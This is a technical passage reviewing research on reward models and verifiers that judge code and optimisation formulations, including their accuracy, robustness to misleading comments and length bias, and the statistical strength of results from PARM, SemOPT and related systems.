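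AceCodeRM-7B was better than Skywork at choosing among eight programs in Zhu and colleagues' test but far worse at ranking forty here. One possible reason is that the forty programs came from several language models, and a reward model that responds to a writer's style could misrank them because of differences in style. This problem doesn't arise when one model writes all the candidates. The larger AceCodeRM-32B also had mixed results, scoring only 73.7% on functional correctness, 9 points below the 7B version, although its ranking of the forty Python programs had a much higher correlation with pass rates, at 0.34.

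### Correctness, other qualities and other languages

Paul and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer code that is faster, uses less memory, is easier to read and maintain, or is more secure. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
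| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 61.3% | 66.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 61.3% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5% | 55.5% | 60.6% | 59.4% | 57.6% |

Existing reward models were much better at judging correctness than any other quality. This is unsurprising for CodeScaler and AceCodeRM, since a slow program and a fast one can pass the same tests and get the same execution label. The team trained its own family of reward models, Themis-RM, on over 350,000 pairs covering all five qualities, with instructions that usually named the quality to judge.

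Part of Themis-RM's lead comes from training on data similar to the test. The team kept the projects that supplied its bug fixes separate from those in the benchmark, but it took competition programs for training from some of the same collections the benchmark used. Training on correctness evidently does little to teach a reward model to judge speed. A version of Themis-RM trained only on correctness pairs scored 90.3% on correctness and 58.8% on speed, while one trained only on speed pairs scored 74.9% on correctness and 82.7% on speed.

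The results by programming language can mislead, because the pairs in each language cover a different mix of qualities. CodeScaler scored 84.9% in Go and 76.5% in Python, even though its training programs came from DeepCoder, which uses Python. About 76% of the Go pairs concern correctness, compared with 40% of the Python pairs, and another 26% of the Python pairs concern speed. If CodeScaler's accuracy on each quality were the same in every language, it would still score about 84% in Go and 76% in Python, so the mix accounts for nearly all of the difference.

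Comparing differently trained models on the same pairs avoids this problem. Paul and colleagues trained copies of their 8B model on 50,000 pairs each. On Python and JavaScript, the copy trained only on Python matched the copy trained on all eight languages, but on C, C#, C++, Go and Java it was 12 to 15 points worse. Python and JavaScript determine types while a program runs, whereas the other five languages check them beforehand. A copy trained only on Java showed the reverse tendency. A reward model trained on one language therefore needs separate testing before anyone relies on it for a very different one.

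### Programs that are almost right

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, January 2026) studies generative reward models trained to predict the results of running code. These models, called verifiers, read a problem and two to five programs, exactly one of which passes every test. They reason in words, then name the program they predict will pass. The researchers ran all the programs, which language models had written in Python, C++ and Java for competition problems, and used different problems for training and testing.

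In the training lists, every wrong program passed at most half of the tests. The team then tested the verifiers on similar lists, lists written by stronger language models, lists where every wrong program passed 70 to 90% of the tests, and lists with misleading edits. Choosing at random would be right 32% of the time.

| Verifier | Similar lists | Stronger writers | Nearly correct programs | Misleading edits |
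|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, long reasoning | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7B, long reasoning | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| 14B, long reasoning | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |
| 14B, reasoning limited to a quarter of that length in training | 73.2% | 65.0% | 54.6% | 58.1% |
| 14B, short explanations | 63.5% | 55.1% | 44.2% | 54.2% |

The largest verifier's accuracy fell only 4 points when stronger models wrote the programs, but 21 points when the wrong programs were nearly correct. Part of the 21-point drop came from answers with no usable verdict, which made up about 10% of its answers on nearly correct programs and 2% on similar lists. Among usable verdicts, accuracy still fell from about 90% to 74%, so nearly correct programs are harder for it, as we would expect from the arithmetic about random tests.

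Longer reasoning raised the 14B verifier's scores in every column of the results table, as one would expect if it works by tracing what programs do on particular inputs. More training compute did not always help. A version trained once on a stored set of judgements used about a fifth of the full method's compute and scored slightly higher on nearly correct programs, at 67.6%.

The team also tried ordinary best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Choosing at random solved 15.6% of the problems, choosing with the best verifier solved 24.8%, and choosing by actual execution solved 26.2%. The best verifier achieved about 87% of execution's improvement over random choice without running any code. The best 7B verifier achieved 68% and the best 1.5B verifier 41%.

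This impressive result is compatible with 67% accuracy on nearly correct programs, because many wrong programs in an ordinary sample are badly wrong and some samples contain several correct ones. The figure also excludes the 74% of problems for which none of the 16 programs worked. A verifier that had to choose a program for those problems would always choose a wrong one, so a user who trusted its choices would receive a wrong program about three times in four across all problems.

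Paul and colleagues also conclude that reward models that reason in writing before they judge make poor use of the extra computation when they score one program at a time. One such model with 14 billion parameters, R3-Qwen3-14B, scored only 45.4% over their whole benchmark, which is below chance. If it gives both programs 8 out of 10, the benchmark presumably counts the tie as a failure. Venkatkrishna and colleagues' best 14B verifier, which compares programs side by side, scored 85.3% on the same benchmark, while the best existing reward model in Paul and colleagues' comparison scored 81.2%. The poor results therefore seem to come at least as much from turning judgements into coarse scores as from the reasoning.

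### From mathematics to code

Proofs and programs both require careful reasoning, but reward models trained on mathematics do not consistently judge code better than general-purpose models of similar size. Paul and colleagues report that mathematics-trained models do better than average on code, though only at judging whether algorithms are correct, and the average includes many weak models. Among reward models with 70 to 72 billion parameters that return a number, AceMath-72B-RM scored 84.8% on functional correctness and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B scored 79.9%, while general-purpose models scored between 82.9% and 88.8%. AceMath-7B-RM scored 77.4%, below all but one of the general-purpose models of about its size.

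Those models differ in much more than their training subject. A closer comparison uses two descendants of internlm2-7b-reward, which their names describe as trained on 100,000 examples of code and of mathematics:

| Reward model | Functional correctness | All five qualities |
|---|---|---|
| internlm2-7b-reward, the starting point | 79.3% | 71.7% |
| Further trained on code | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| Further trained on mathematics | 77.8% | 70.3% |

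Training on mathematics gave a result within about 2 points of training on code, so the two are arguably comparable. But training on mathematics also made the starting model slightly worse at judging code. Studies that use different baselines can therefore seem to disagree about transfer even when their results are similar.

Transfer from code to mathematics looks stronger. Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler only on code, yet its accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics rose from the Skywork model's 75.0% to 79.9%, a larger gain than the one on RM-Bench's code, from 73.6% to 76.9%. Training on execution labels may have made the model less sensitive to style without teaching it any mathematics. Over the whole benchmark, accuracy rose by 4.8 points on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, but by only 0.7 on the easy ones.

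All of these models score whole answers. Transfer might be weaker for process reward models, which score individual steps. A reader can often check a line of algebra against the line before it, but whether a line of code is correct may depend on code that hasn't been written yet.

### Comments, names and length

Comments and variable names don't affect what a program does, so they shouldn't affect its score. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested twelve misleading edits on general reasoning models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, before any training as verifiers. Each model chose between a correct and an incorrect program, once with the original text and once with the edit. The team then measured what share of the changed choices went to the wrong program. A share near 50% means the edit didn't push the model toward either program.

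| Edit | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that the correct program is incorrect | 60% | 81% | 86% |
| A claim that the wrong program is the competition's reference solution | 58% | 78% | 85% |
| Comments in the correct program that describe an error it doesn't have | 53% | 76% | 82% |
| A statement that the wrong program is correct | 64% | 77% | 75% |
| Obscure names for variables and functions in the correct program | 54% | 60% | 54% |
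| Compressed formatting in the correct program | 50% | 52% | 50% |

False statements about correctness misled the models far more than ugly code did. The table doesn't show how often each model changed its choice, so the larger models' higher shares don't necessarily mean they are more easily misled. A model that rarely changes its choice can have a high share and still make few mistakes.

The six most misleading edits, shown in the last column of the verifier results, lowered the score of the 14B verifier with long reasoning by 4 points and that of the one trained with a quarter of the reasoning length by 15. None of the verifiers in that table had trained on misleading edits, so careful reasoning alone seems to offer some protection.

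Training on executed programs can also make reward models that return a number harder to mislead. Paul and colleagues tested such models on pairs of programs, using the same collection of misleading edits. In Python, the Skywork model chose correctly 57.7% of the time and CodeScaler 75.4%, although the two scored almost the same on ordinary correctness pairs. AceCodeRM-7B chose correctly 63.0% of the time, and Themis-RM-32B did best at 83.0%.

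Zhu and colleagues conclude that CodeScaler partly uses length as a sign of quality. They examined 347 groups in which it gave the highest score to an incorrect program. These programs were 28% longer than the correct programs it ranked first in other groups, and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. In 166 groups, it gave the lowest score to a correct program. These programs were half as long as the incorrect programs it ranked last in other groups.

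That may be true, but the comparisons are between different problems. Harder problems need longer programs and also lead to more mistakes, so the wrong programs CodeScaler ranks first would tend to be longer even if it ignored length. Similarly, a correct program is most likely to be ranked last when nearly all the programs are correct, which happens on easy problems with short solutions.

Both programs in the ball exercise attempt the same problem, and the wrong one scored higher. It is longer, at 661 characters to the correct program's 278, but it also has a comment explaining almost every step, while the correct program has none. Removing the comments and scoring both programs again would show whether the comments account for the difference.

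## Do reward models pick better formulations and code for optimisation problems?

*PEARL* (2026), which describes a system that builds optimisation models with a solver's help, argues that nobody can reliably judge such a model from its text alone and that its correctness usually becomes clear only when the program runs. PARM, the pipeline that Fan and colleagues published in April 2026, picks a formulation before any code exists, then picks a program before running it, so it depends on the text being at least somewhat informative about correctness.

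### Two rounds of selection

The system uses two small language models, one for formulations and one for code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct writes 32 formulations of the word problem, each laid out as sets, parameters, variables, an objective and constraints. A reward model scores all 32 and keeps the highest-scoring one. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct then writes 32 Python programs from that formulation, and a second reward model selects one in the same way. The full system can also send a failed program back for repair, but the results below come from runs without that step.

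This procedure needs only 64 scores, whereas writing 32 programs for every formulation would mean scoring 1,024 programs. But it discards 31 formulations before anyone has tried to code them. If the chosen formulation leaves out the workshop's storage limit, the programs scored by the code reward model will probably leave it out too.

Both reward models start out as process reward models for mathematics. For formulations, Fan and colleagues tried both a Skywork model and a Qwen model, and for code they always used the Skywork model. This model differs from the Skywork-Reward models used to judge general mathematics and code. Skywork built it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which also writes PARM's formulations, so the two models may misinterpret a problem in the same way.

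Qwen's model gives each step a value between 0 and 1. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) multiplies these values to score a whole answer. Fan and colleagues don't explain how they combine the step values. If they also multiply, ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60 and eleven give 0.57, so a formulation that leaves out a constraint could score higher just for being shorter.

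### How PARM labels formulations and code

To get training data, Fan and colleagues ran the pipeline without reward models on 50 or 100 problems from the easy or the complex part of Mamo. They sampled several formulations per problem and several programs per formulation, then checked every program. A program passes if it runs and, when a reference answer is available, its optimum matches that answer. The labels are:

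- program: 1 if it passes, otherwise 0
- formulation: 1 if at least one program written from it passes, otherwise 0

Nobody has to mark formulations by hand, and the label reflects whether the second model can turn a formulation into working code. But a mathematically correct formulation can be labelled incorrect, or an incorrect one labelled correct.

A poor formulation can get credit when a coding mistake cancels its error. Candidate B's formulation reverses the ratio between tables and chairs, so a faithful program returns 450. If one program accidentally reverses the ratio again, it returns 400 and passes, and B's formulation gets a 1. If each program has a 2% chance of such a mistake, the chance that at least one of 32 programs passes is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. Candidate C's formulation can pass without a coding mistake, because faithful programs return 400 even without the storage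 limit.

A correct formulation can also fail because it is hard to code. Suppose a formulation states the workshop problem correctly in general notation, with index sets for products and resources, but the small coding model gets the indices wrong every time. All its programs crash, so the formulation gets a 0, just as a wrong one would. Fan and colleagues want the reward model to avoid such formulations, since a correct but overcomplicated one is no use to the rest of the pipeline. The 0 makes sense for choosing what to pass to this coding model, but it is wrong as a judgement of the mathematics, and a better coding model could turn it into a 1.

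The label also treats a formulation with one passing program in 32 the same as one with 31. The code reward model doesn't always find a passing program when there is one, so the share of programs that pass would probably be a better target.

### Training and pairwise accuracy

Each training pair has a candidate labelled 1 and a candidate labelled 0. Formulation pairs share a problem, and code pairs share a formulation. Fan and colleagues give the loss as the average over all pairs of

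loss = −log σ((r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) / β)

with β = 0.1. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the gap between the scores multiplied by ten. If the better formulation scores 0.6 and the worse one 0.4, the gap of 0.2 becomes 2 and the loss is about 0.13. Without β it would be about 0.60, so training would keep pushing the two scores apart. The two language models that write the candidates stay fixed.

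After training, the reward models had these pairwise accuracies on held-out pairs:

| Problems used | Formulations, Skywork | Formulations, Qwen | Code, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 56% | 51% | 88% |
| 50 complex | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| 100 easy | 66% | 60% | 86% |
| 100 complex | 69% | 63% | 84% |

The reward models were much better at ranking code than formulations. One likely reason is that many of the failing programs crash, often because of a mistake visible in the text. The code figures combine these programs with ones that run but return a wrong value, so even 88% gives little information about how well the reward model would reject a program like B.

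The figures may also be too high. Fan and colleagues held out a tenth of the data but don't say whether they split it by problem or by pair. The 50 complex problems produced 40,806 code pairs, more than 800 per problem, so a random split by pair would also put nearly every test program in the training set. A split by problem would leave only five or ten problems for testing. The two lowest formulation figures, 51% and 56%, rest on about 75 pairs, too few to distinguish them from guessing.

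It is also unclear what the reported accuracy measures. Fan and colleagues call their method direct preference optimisation and trained with TRL, a Hugging Face software library. The standard version of this method, given in *OR-PRM* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), compares answers by how much more likely the trained model is to write each one than the original model was. The *TRL documentation* uses the same comparison to define the accuracy measure that Fan and colleagues report. But PARM chooses candidates by a score, so if the reported accuracy comes from these probabilities, it may not show how accurate the scores are.

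The selection results avoid most of these problems because they come from benchmarks outside the training data and depend only on the chosen program.

### Programs that run and programs that are right

Fan and colleagues define solving accuracy in two ways, as a share of the programs that ran and as a share of all evaluated solutions. Their numbers fit the second definition. Without a reward model, programs ran for five of the 19 ComplexOR problems, an execution rate of 0.26, and the solving accuracy was 0.11. That matches two correct programs out of 19, whereas even one correct program out of five would give 0.20. The calculations below therefore use all problems as the denominator.

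NL4Opt has 100 problems in this study, so the rates convert directly into counts:

| How the formulation and code were chosen | Doesn't run | Runs, wrong answer | Runs, right answer | Right answers among running programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample of each, no reward model | 21 | 40 | 39 | 0.49 |
| Skywork for both, unadapted | 8 | 48 | 44 | 0.48 |
| Skywork for both, adapted | 12 | 38 | 50 | 0.57 |
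| Qwen and Skywork, unadapted | 14 | 37 | 49 | 0.57 |
| Qwen and Skywork, adapted | 6 | 45 | 49 | 0.52 |

The unadapted Skywork model, which was not trained on the pipeline's own results, raised the execution rate from 0.79 to 0.92, but solving accuracy only from 0.39 to 0.44. Without it, about 49% of the programs that ran were right. At that same rate, raising the execution rate to 0.92 would by itself have raised solving accuracy to about 0.45, so the model's gain came mostly from more code that runs.

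That comparison may be slightly unfair to the unadapted model. The problems that gain a running program are probably harder than average, so fewer than 49% of the new programs should be right. A ratio of 0.48 could therefore mean that the model also helped a little with correctness. But the number of programs that run and return a wrong answer rose from 40 to 48, which leaves anyone using the pipeline without an answer key worse off in one respect.

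Adapting the Skywork model seems to fix this. The adapted version produced four fewer running programs than the unadapted one but six more right answers. But with the Qwen model scoring formulations on NL4Opt, the unadapted pair already got 49 right answers, and adapting both models added eight running programs and no right answers.

IndustryOR also has 100 problems, but far fewer were solved correctly. A single sample produced a running program for 40 problems and a right answer for 9. Selecting programs with the unadapted Skywork model raised these counts to 50 and 11, and the adapted model raised them to 53 and 13. The fractions of running programs that gave right answers were 0.23, 0.22 and 0.25, so here too most of the improvement comes from having more programs that run. The adapted Qwen and Skywork pair did best, with 54 programs running and 16 giving right answers.

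The four benchmarks contain 284 problems in total. Based on rounded percentages, about 145 programs ran and 56 were right without a reward model. With the unadapted Skywork model, about 175 ran and 65 were right, and with the adapted one, about 174 ran and 73 were right. For the Qwen and Skywork pair, adaptation raised the counts from about 174 and 68 to 184 and 75. Adaptation gave a modest gain of seven or eight right programs in both cases.

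Selection helped more when the models writing the programs were weaker. Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment with two 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, which solved only 13% of NL4Opt from a single sample. The unadapted Skywork model raised this to 28% and the adapted one to 30%. The execution rate rose from 27% to 58% and 59%, so the share of running programs that were right hardly changed, at 0.48, 0.48 and 0.51. On IndustryOR, the adapted model did worse, with 7 right answers compared with 13 for the unadapted one. The 13 is odd, though, because it implies that 13 of only 17 running programs were right, while that share never exceeds one in three on this benchmark when Qwen models write the programs.

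### One reward model at a time

Fan and colleagues also switched off one adapted Skywork model at a time, replacing its choice among 32 with a single sample:

| Reward models in use | NL4Opt: runs | NL4Opt: right | IndustryOR: runs | IndustryOR: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 39 | 40 | 9 |
| Formulations only | 85 | 47 | 46 | 12 |
| Code only | 85 | 48 | 45 | 12 |
| Both | 88 | 50 | 53 | 13 |

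On NL4Opt, the formulation reward model alone added eight correct answers and the code reward model alone added nine, but both together added only eleven. Fan and colleagues conclude that the contributions are not redundant. That seems right for execution on IndustryOR, where the separate gains were six and five points and the combined gain was thirteen. For accuracy, the contributions overlap heavily, and a user with limited computing could get most of the benefit from either stage.

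The formulation result is some evidence against the strict reading of *PEARL*'s claim. The formulation reward model is given no code or solver output, but it raised the number of right answers from 39 to 47. The ratio of right answers to programs that ran also rose, from 0.49 to 0.55, so the model didn't just pick formulations that were easy to code. The effect was less reliable on other datasets. On NLP4LP, a set of 65 textbook problems, solving accuracy fell from 0.09 to 0.08 with the formulation reward model alone and rose to 0.12 with the code reward model alone. On ComplexOR, every configuration produced two right answers.

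The formulation reward model helped about as much as the code reward model, although its pairwise accuracy was at most 69% and the code reward model's was up to 88%. The two accuracies are not comparable because they come from different sets of pairs. If most of the code reward model's accuracy comes from recognising programs that crash, it may have little advantage once most of the candidates run.

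### More candidates

With both adapted reward models, more candidates meant more right answers:

| Candidates per stage | NL4Opt | IndustryOR | NLP4LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no reward model | 39% | 9% | 9% |
| 16, random choice | 39% | 11% | 11% |
| 16, reward models | 47% | 11% | 11% |
| 32, reward models | 50% | 13% | 12% |
| 48, random choice | 39% | 11% | 9% |
| 48, reward models | 52% | 16% | 14% |

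Accuracy didn't fall at N = 48, so there is no sign yet that a few bad candidates with inflated scores are being chosen often enough to lower it. That could still happen with larger samples.

Picking at random from 48 samples is the same as taking one sample, so the expected result of random choice can't depend on N, the number of samples. Fan and colleagues use random choice to show that the gains come from the reward models rather than from sampling more, but their random-choice rows measure noise instead. Three ways of choosing without any information gave execution rates of 40%, 45% and 42% on IndustryOR. At N = 16, the reward models got the same number of right answers as random choice on both IndustryOR and NLP4LP.

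### How strong is the evidence?

On ComplexOR, one problem is worth more than five percentage points. The larger benchmarks have only 100 problems, so the uncertainty is still large. These are the standard errors of the main differences, treating the two results in each comparison as independent:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt execution, single sample to unadapted Skywork | 13 points | 4.9 |
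| NL4Opt accuracy, single sample to unadapted Skywork | 5 points | 7.0 |
| NL4Opt accuracy, single sample to adapted Skywork | 11 points | 7.0 |
| NL4Opt accuracy, unadapted to adapted Skywork | 6 points | 7.0 |
| IndustryOR accuracy, single sample to adapted Skywork | 4 points | 4.4 |
| NL4Opt accuracy with DeepSeek writers, single sample to adapted Skywork | 17 points | 5.7 |

A difference needs to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gains in execution and the accuracy gain with the DeepSeek writers are that large, but the other accuracy gains aren't. The difference between the unadapted and adapted versions, which matters most for PARM's central claim, is smaller than its standard error.

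The standard errors in the table are somewhat too large, because each comparison tested both methods on the same problems. The correct error depends on how many problems changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, which Fan and colleagues don't report. If the adapted Skywork model solved 21 NL4Opt problems that the single sample missed, and missed 10 that the single sample solved, the standard error of the 11-point gain would be 5.5 points, and the gain would just pass. The ratio of right answers to running programs is even less certain, because the difference between 0.48 and 0.57 has a standard error of about 0.07.

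The labels add more uncertainty, because the original IndustryOR and NL4Opt contain many errors and Fan and colleagues don't mention using cleaned versions. Some programs marked wrong may therefore be right, which would make it harder for any reward model to show a gain.

PARM's tables also omit pass@N, so they don't show how many problems a perfect selector could have solved. If at least one candidate was right for 60% of NL4Opt problems, the adapted model's rise from 39% to 50% was about half of the possible gain. If the figure was 90%, the rise was about a fifth. The limit may be fairly low, since Fan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes the candidates similar. It also depends on which programs are counted. The limit is lower for the 32 programs written from the chosen formulation than for all the programs that the pipeline could have written from any of the 32 formulations.

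Finally, the pipeline's starting point is very low on some benchmarks. A single sample solved 9% of NLP4LP, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 50% for an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B on a cleaned version. Cleaning can't explain that gap. PARM's problems are a smaller subset, and its limit of 1,280 tokens per answer may cut some programs short, but Fan and colleagues don't investigate the cause. Only 32% of the single-sample programs ran on NLP4LP. A reward model that finds runnable code is valuable when most programs fail, but it would add much less if nearly all of them ran.

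The two studies' results are closer on NL4Opt. In Wang and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 41% to 52% when their own reward model chose among eight solutions, similar to PARM's rise from 39% to 50%.

### Comparisons with voting and with a ceiling

Wang and colleagues do report pass@N. Their reward model, OR-PRM, writes a critique of each step and keeps the solution with the most steps it considers correct. With Qwen2.5-14B writing eight solutions per problem, the results on cleaned versions of Mamo's two parts were:

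| Method | Easy problems | Complex problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution, main results | 66.2% | 3.6% |
| Single solution, ablation | 72.1% | 9.9% |
| Majority vote over all eight | 50.8% | 3.6% |
| Majority vote without failed programs | 88.3% | 9.9% |
| OR-PRM | 89.4% | 12.6% |
| Pass@8 | 94.7% | 23.4% |

OR-PRM recovered about 80% of the possible gain on the easy problems. On the complex ones, it recovered 45% or 20%, depending on which of the two single-solution figures is the right baseline. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference between these figures.

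A simple vote did almost as well as OR-PRM once Wang and colleagues removed the programs that failed, coming within 1.1 points on the easy problems and 2.7 on the complex ones. The percentages for the complex problems fit a set of 111, so 2.7 points is three problems. Counting failed programs as votes produced poor results, probably because "no answer" often won. As in PARM, most of the gain seems to come from avoiding programs that don't run. Unlike a reward model, voting requires running all eight programs.

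There is better evidence for choosing among running programs in *StepORLM*, where Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model that reads a whole solution before judging its steps. It looks at up to four solutions in turn and accepts the first one it finds correct. They compared it with other ways of choosing, including one based on solver execution, which presumably accepts a solution when its program runs successfully. With ORLM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for optimisation, writing the solutions, the results were:

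| Method | NL4Opt, cleaned | Average over all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| Majority vote | 78.7% | 65.9% |
| Solver execution | 82.2% | 69.9% |
| Reward model that returns numbers | 75.1% | 70.2% |
| Generative reward model | 91.5% | 75.0% |

The generative reward model beat solver execution by 9.3 points on NL4Opt. Cleaning leaves about 213 problems, so the lead is about 20 problems, or nearly three standard errors. If solver execution works as presumed, the reward model must have rejected many programs that ran but were wrong. The reward model that returns numbers, the kind PARM uses, averaged about the same as solver execution.

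The generative reward model's advantage was smaller when a stronger model, StepORLM's own language model, wrote the solutions. The reward model averaged 85.6% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for solver execution. On NL4Opt, accuracy fell slightly, from 97.7% for a single solution to 97.2% with the reward model.

### A larger test on school mathematics

PARM's statistically clearest result comes from outside optimisation. Fan and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline for GSM8K, the set of school word problems, with a solution plan in place of the formulation and a Python program that prints the answer. They trained new reward models on all 7,473 of its training problems, sampling ten plans per problem and ten programs per plan. The results on 1,319 test problems, with 32 candidates at each stage, were:

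| Reward models in use | Runs | Right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 92.7% |
| Plans only | 99.3% | 94.5% |
| Code only | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Both | 100% | 96.3% |

The 3.6-point gain is four times its standard error and cuts the number of wrong answers from 96 to 49. Nearly every program already ran, so fewer failed runs can explain at most 1.4 points of the gain. The reward models do seem to choose better answers here, and choosing the plan matters more than choosing the code.

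Fan and colleagues present this as evidence that their approach transfers to another field. The training method does transfer, but they had to train new reward models, using at least 70 times as many problems as for the optimisation ones. GSM8K problems also require a calculation rather than a set of constraints, so a plan that leaves out a condition usually gets the wrong answer, whereas candidate C leaves one out and still gets the right answer. The experiment also has no unadapted reward model for comparison. The Skywork model was built for mathematics, so it might have produced much of the gain without any training on the pipeline's results.

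## Does training on solver results teach a reward model to spot wrong formulations?

PARM's training labels don't distinguish programs that crash from programs that return a wrong value, so its code reward model can do well just by recognising crashes. SemOPT (Zhou et al., September 2026) removes this shortcut by training its reward model only on programs that run and return a value. All the programs marked wrong are therefore meant to contain semantic errors, as candidates B and C do.

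### Making wrong programs from correct ones

GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI language model, wrote several programs for each of 3,000 problems from OR-Instruct. Zhou and colleagues discarded programs that crashed or that the solver found infeasible. They marked the rest correct if the optimum was within one part in a million of the reference answer, and incorrect otherwise. The discarding step would remove candidate E as well as D. E's mistake is as much a modelling error as B's, but the solver already detects it.

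Sampled programs contain mostly common mistakes. To add rarer ones, the team took correct programs and made one change at a time, using ten kinds of change to variables, objectives and constraints. Applied to candidate A, some of them give:

| Kind of change | Effect on candidate A | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two variables | the ratio c ≥ 2t becomes t ≥ 2c | 450 |
| Reverse an inequality | the hours limit becomes 4t + c ≥ 60 | 533.33 |
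| Drop a term | the profit becomes 30t | 300 |
| Drop a constraint | the storage limit disappears | 400 |
| Swap two variables | the storage limit becomes c + t ≤ 40 | 400 |

The first change produces candidate B. The fourth produces candidate C, which is more useful for training because optimum matching would mark it correct. The team adds a mutated program to the incorrect examples if it runs and returns any value. But if GPT-4.1 Nano writes C, the team adds it to the correct examples, so the same program can be labeled both correct and incorrect.

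The last change in the table, swapping t and c in a sum, leaves the formulation the same, yet the program would still be added to the incorrect examples. Zhou and colleagues don't describe a check for harmless changes. They also don't train a reward model without the mutations, so it isn't clear how much the mutations help.

Changing one thing at a time makes sense if real mistakes are small. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* reports that modelling errors often sit in specific segments of a formulation. Other errors come from misreading the whole problem. In one IndustryOR problem, a company can meet unmet demand in a later period, so a correct formulation needs an extra variable for the backlog. GPT-4.1 Nano's first attempt left out the backlog and used an ordinary stock equation.

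SemOPT's reward model narrowly ranked the two formulations correctly. It gave 0.56 to the one with the backlog variable and 0.44 to the one without it. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these scores to a 62% probability that the first is better.

In total, the team had 8,254 pairs, about three per problem, and used them to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters.

### What the discrimination figures mean

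Zhou and colleagues tested whether the scores separate correct programs from incorrect ones that also run. ComplexLP is the complex part of Mamo, and the figures are AUROC:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, untrained | GPT-4.1 Nano as judge | SemOPT's reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| ComplexLP | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| ComplexOR | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

An AUROC of 0.55 is barely better than chance, and no threshold makes such a score very useful. If the scores of correct and incorrect programs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts 80% of the correct programs also accepts about 75% of the incorrect ones. At an AUROC of 0.74, such a threshold would still accept about 47% of the incorrect ones.

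GPT-4.1 Nano was judging programs it had written itself. Its results show that a small general model is bad at catching its own modelling errors, but not how well a much stronger general model would do.

The team also reports F1, which here combines the share of accepted programs that are correct with the share of correct programs that the judge accepts. About 65% of single attempts at NL4Opt are correct, so accepting every program would give an F1 of at least 0.79. On NL4Opt, the untrained model's F1 is 0.78 and the trained model's is 0.85.

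The ComplexOR figures are consistent with a test set of only 17 programs, eight correct and nine incorrect. If so, the trained model accepted seven of the correct programs and rejected six of the incorrect ones, while GPT-4.1 Nano accepted all eight correct ones but rejected only two of the incorrect ones. The difference is promising, but with so few programs the standard error of the 0.83 is about 0.10.

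A more basic limitation is that the test programs come from single attempts, apparently one for each problem. The figures are therefore pooled across problems, and differences between easy and hard problems can inflate them.

The figures are therefore less relevant to choosing among programs for one problem than to SemOPT's gate, the confidence threshold below which it starts a search. With a threshold of 0.2, the system solved 53.2% of ComplexLP. Raising the threshold to 0.6 increased this to 82.9%, so roughly 33 of the 111 first programs must have been wrong and scored between 0.2 and 0.6. At 0.8, the system solved only one more problem. The score seems to be a good guide to when the first program needs more work.

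### Why detection alone doesn't fix the answer

Zhou and colleagues compared using the reward model to choose among complete programs, known as reranking, with using it to guide a search. They gave reranking the same number of candidates as the search:

| Method | IndustryOR | ComplexLP | ComplexOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | 47.6% | 41.4% | 44.4% |
| Reranking with the trained reward model | 52.4% | 50.5% | 44.4% |
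| Search over parts of the formulation, trained reward model | 61.9% | 68.5% | 61.1% |
| Three-level search, general language model as judge | 59.5% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Three-level search, trained reward model | 64.3% | 82.9% | 66.7% |

The three benchmarks contain 42, 111 and 18 problems, for a total of 171. A single program solved 74 of them, reranking solved 86, and the three-level search with the trained reward model solved 131.

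Reranking can't select a correct formulation if none of the attempts contains one. On ComplexLP, GPT-4.1 Nano wrote at least one correct program for only 64.9% of problems, even with 64 attempts at each, so a perfect reward model choosing among those attempts would still fail on the other 35%. Suppose GPT-4.1 Nano always translates "at least two chairs for every table" as t ≥ 2c, so that every attempt is a version of candidate B. The reward model might give them all low scores, but reranking would still return one of them.

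The three-level search divides the work into a strategy, a formulation and a program. For the workshop, the strategy would define t and c, decide whether they must be whole numbers, and list requirements that the text only implies. The formulation would state the objective and constraints, and the program would implement them. The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the problem, follow the most promising branch until it reaches a strategy or formulation that the search hasn't developed yet.
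2. Have the language model write four continuations, such as four formulations of the same strategy.
3. Complete one continuation into a program, run it with up to three rounds of repair, and score it. A program that still fails gets 0.
4. Use the score to update the average of the formulation and the strategy that led to the program.

The reward model only ever scores programs, but step 4 passes its scores back to the earlier decisions. The search rates each branch by

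average score + 1.414 × √(ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

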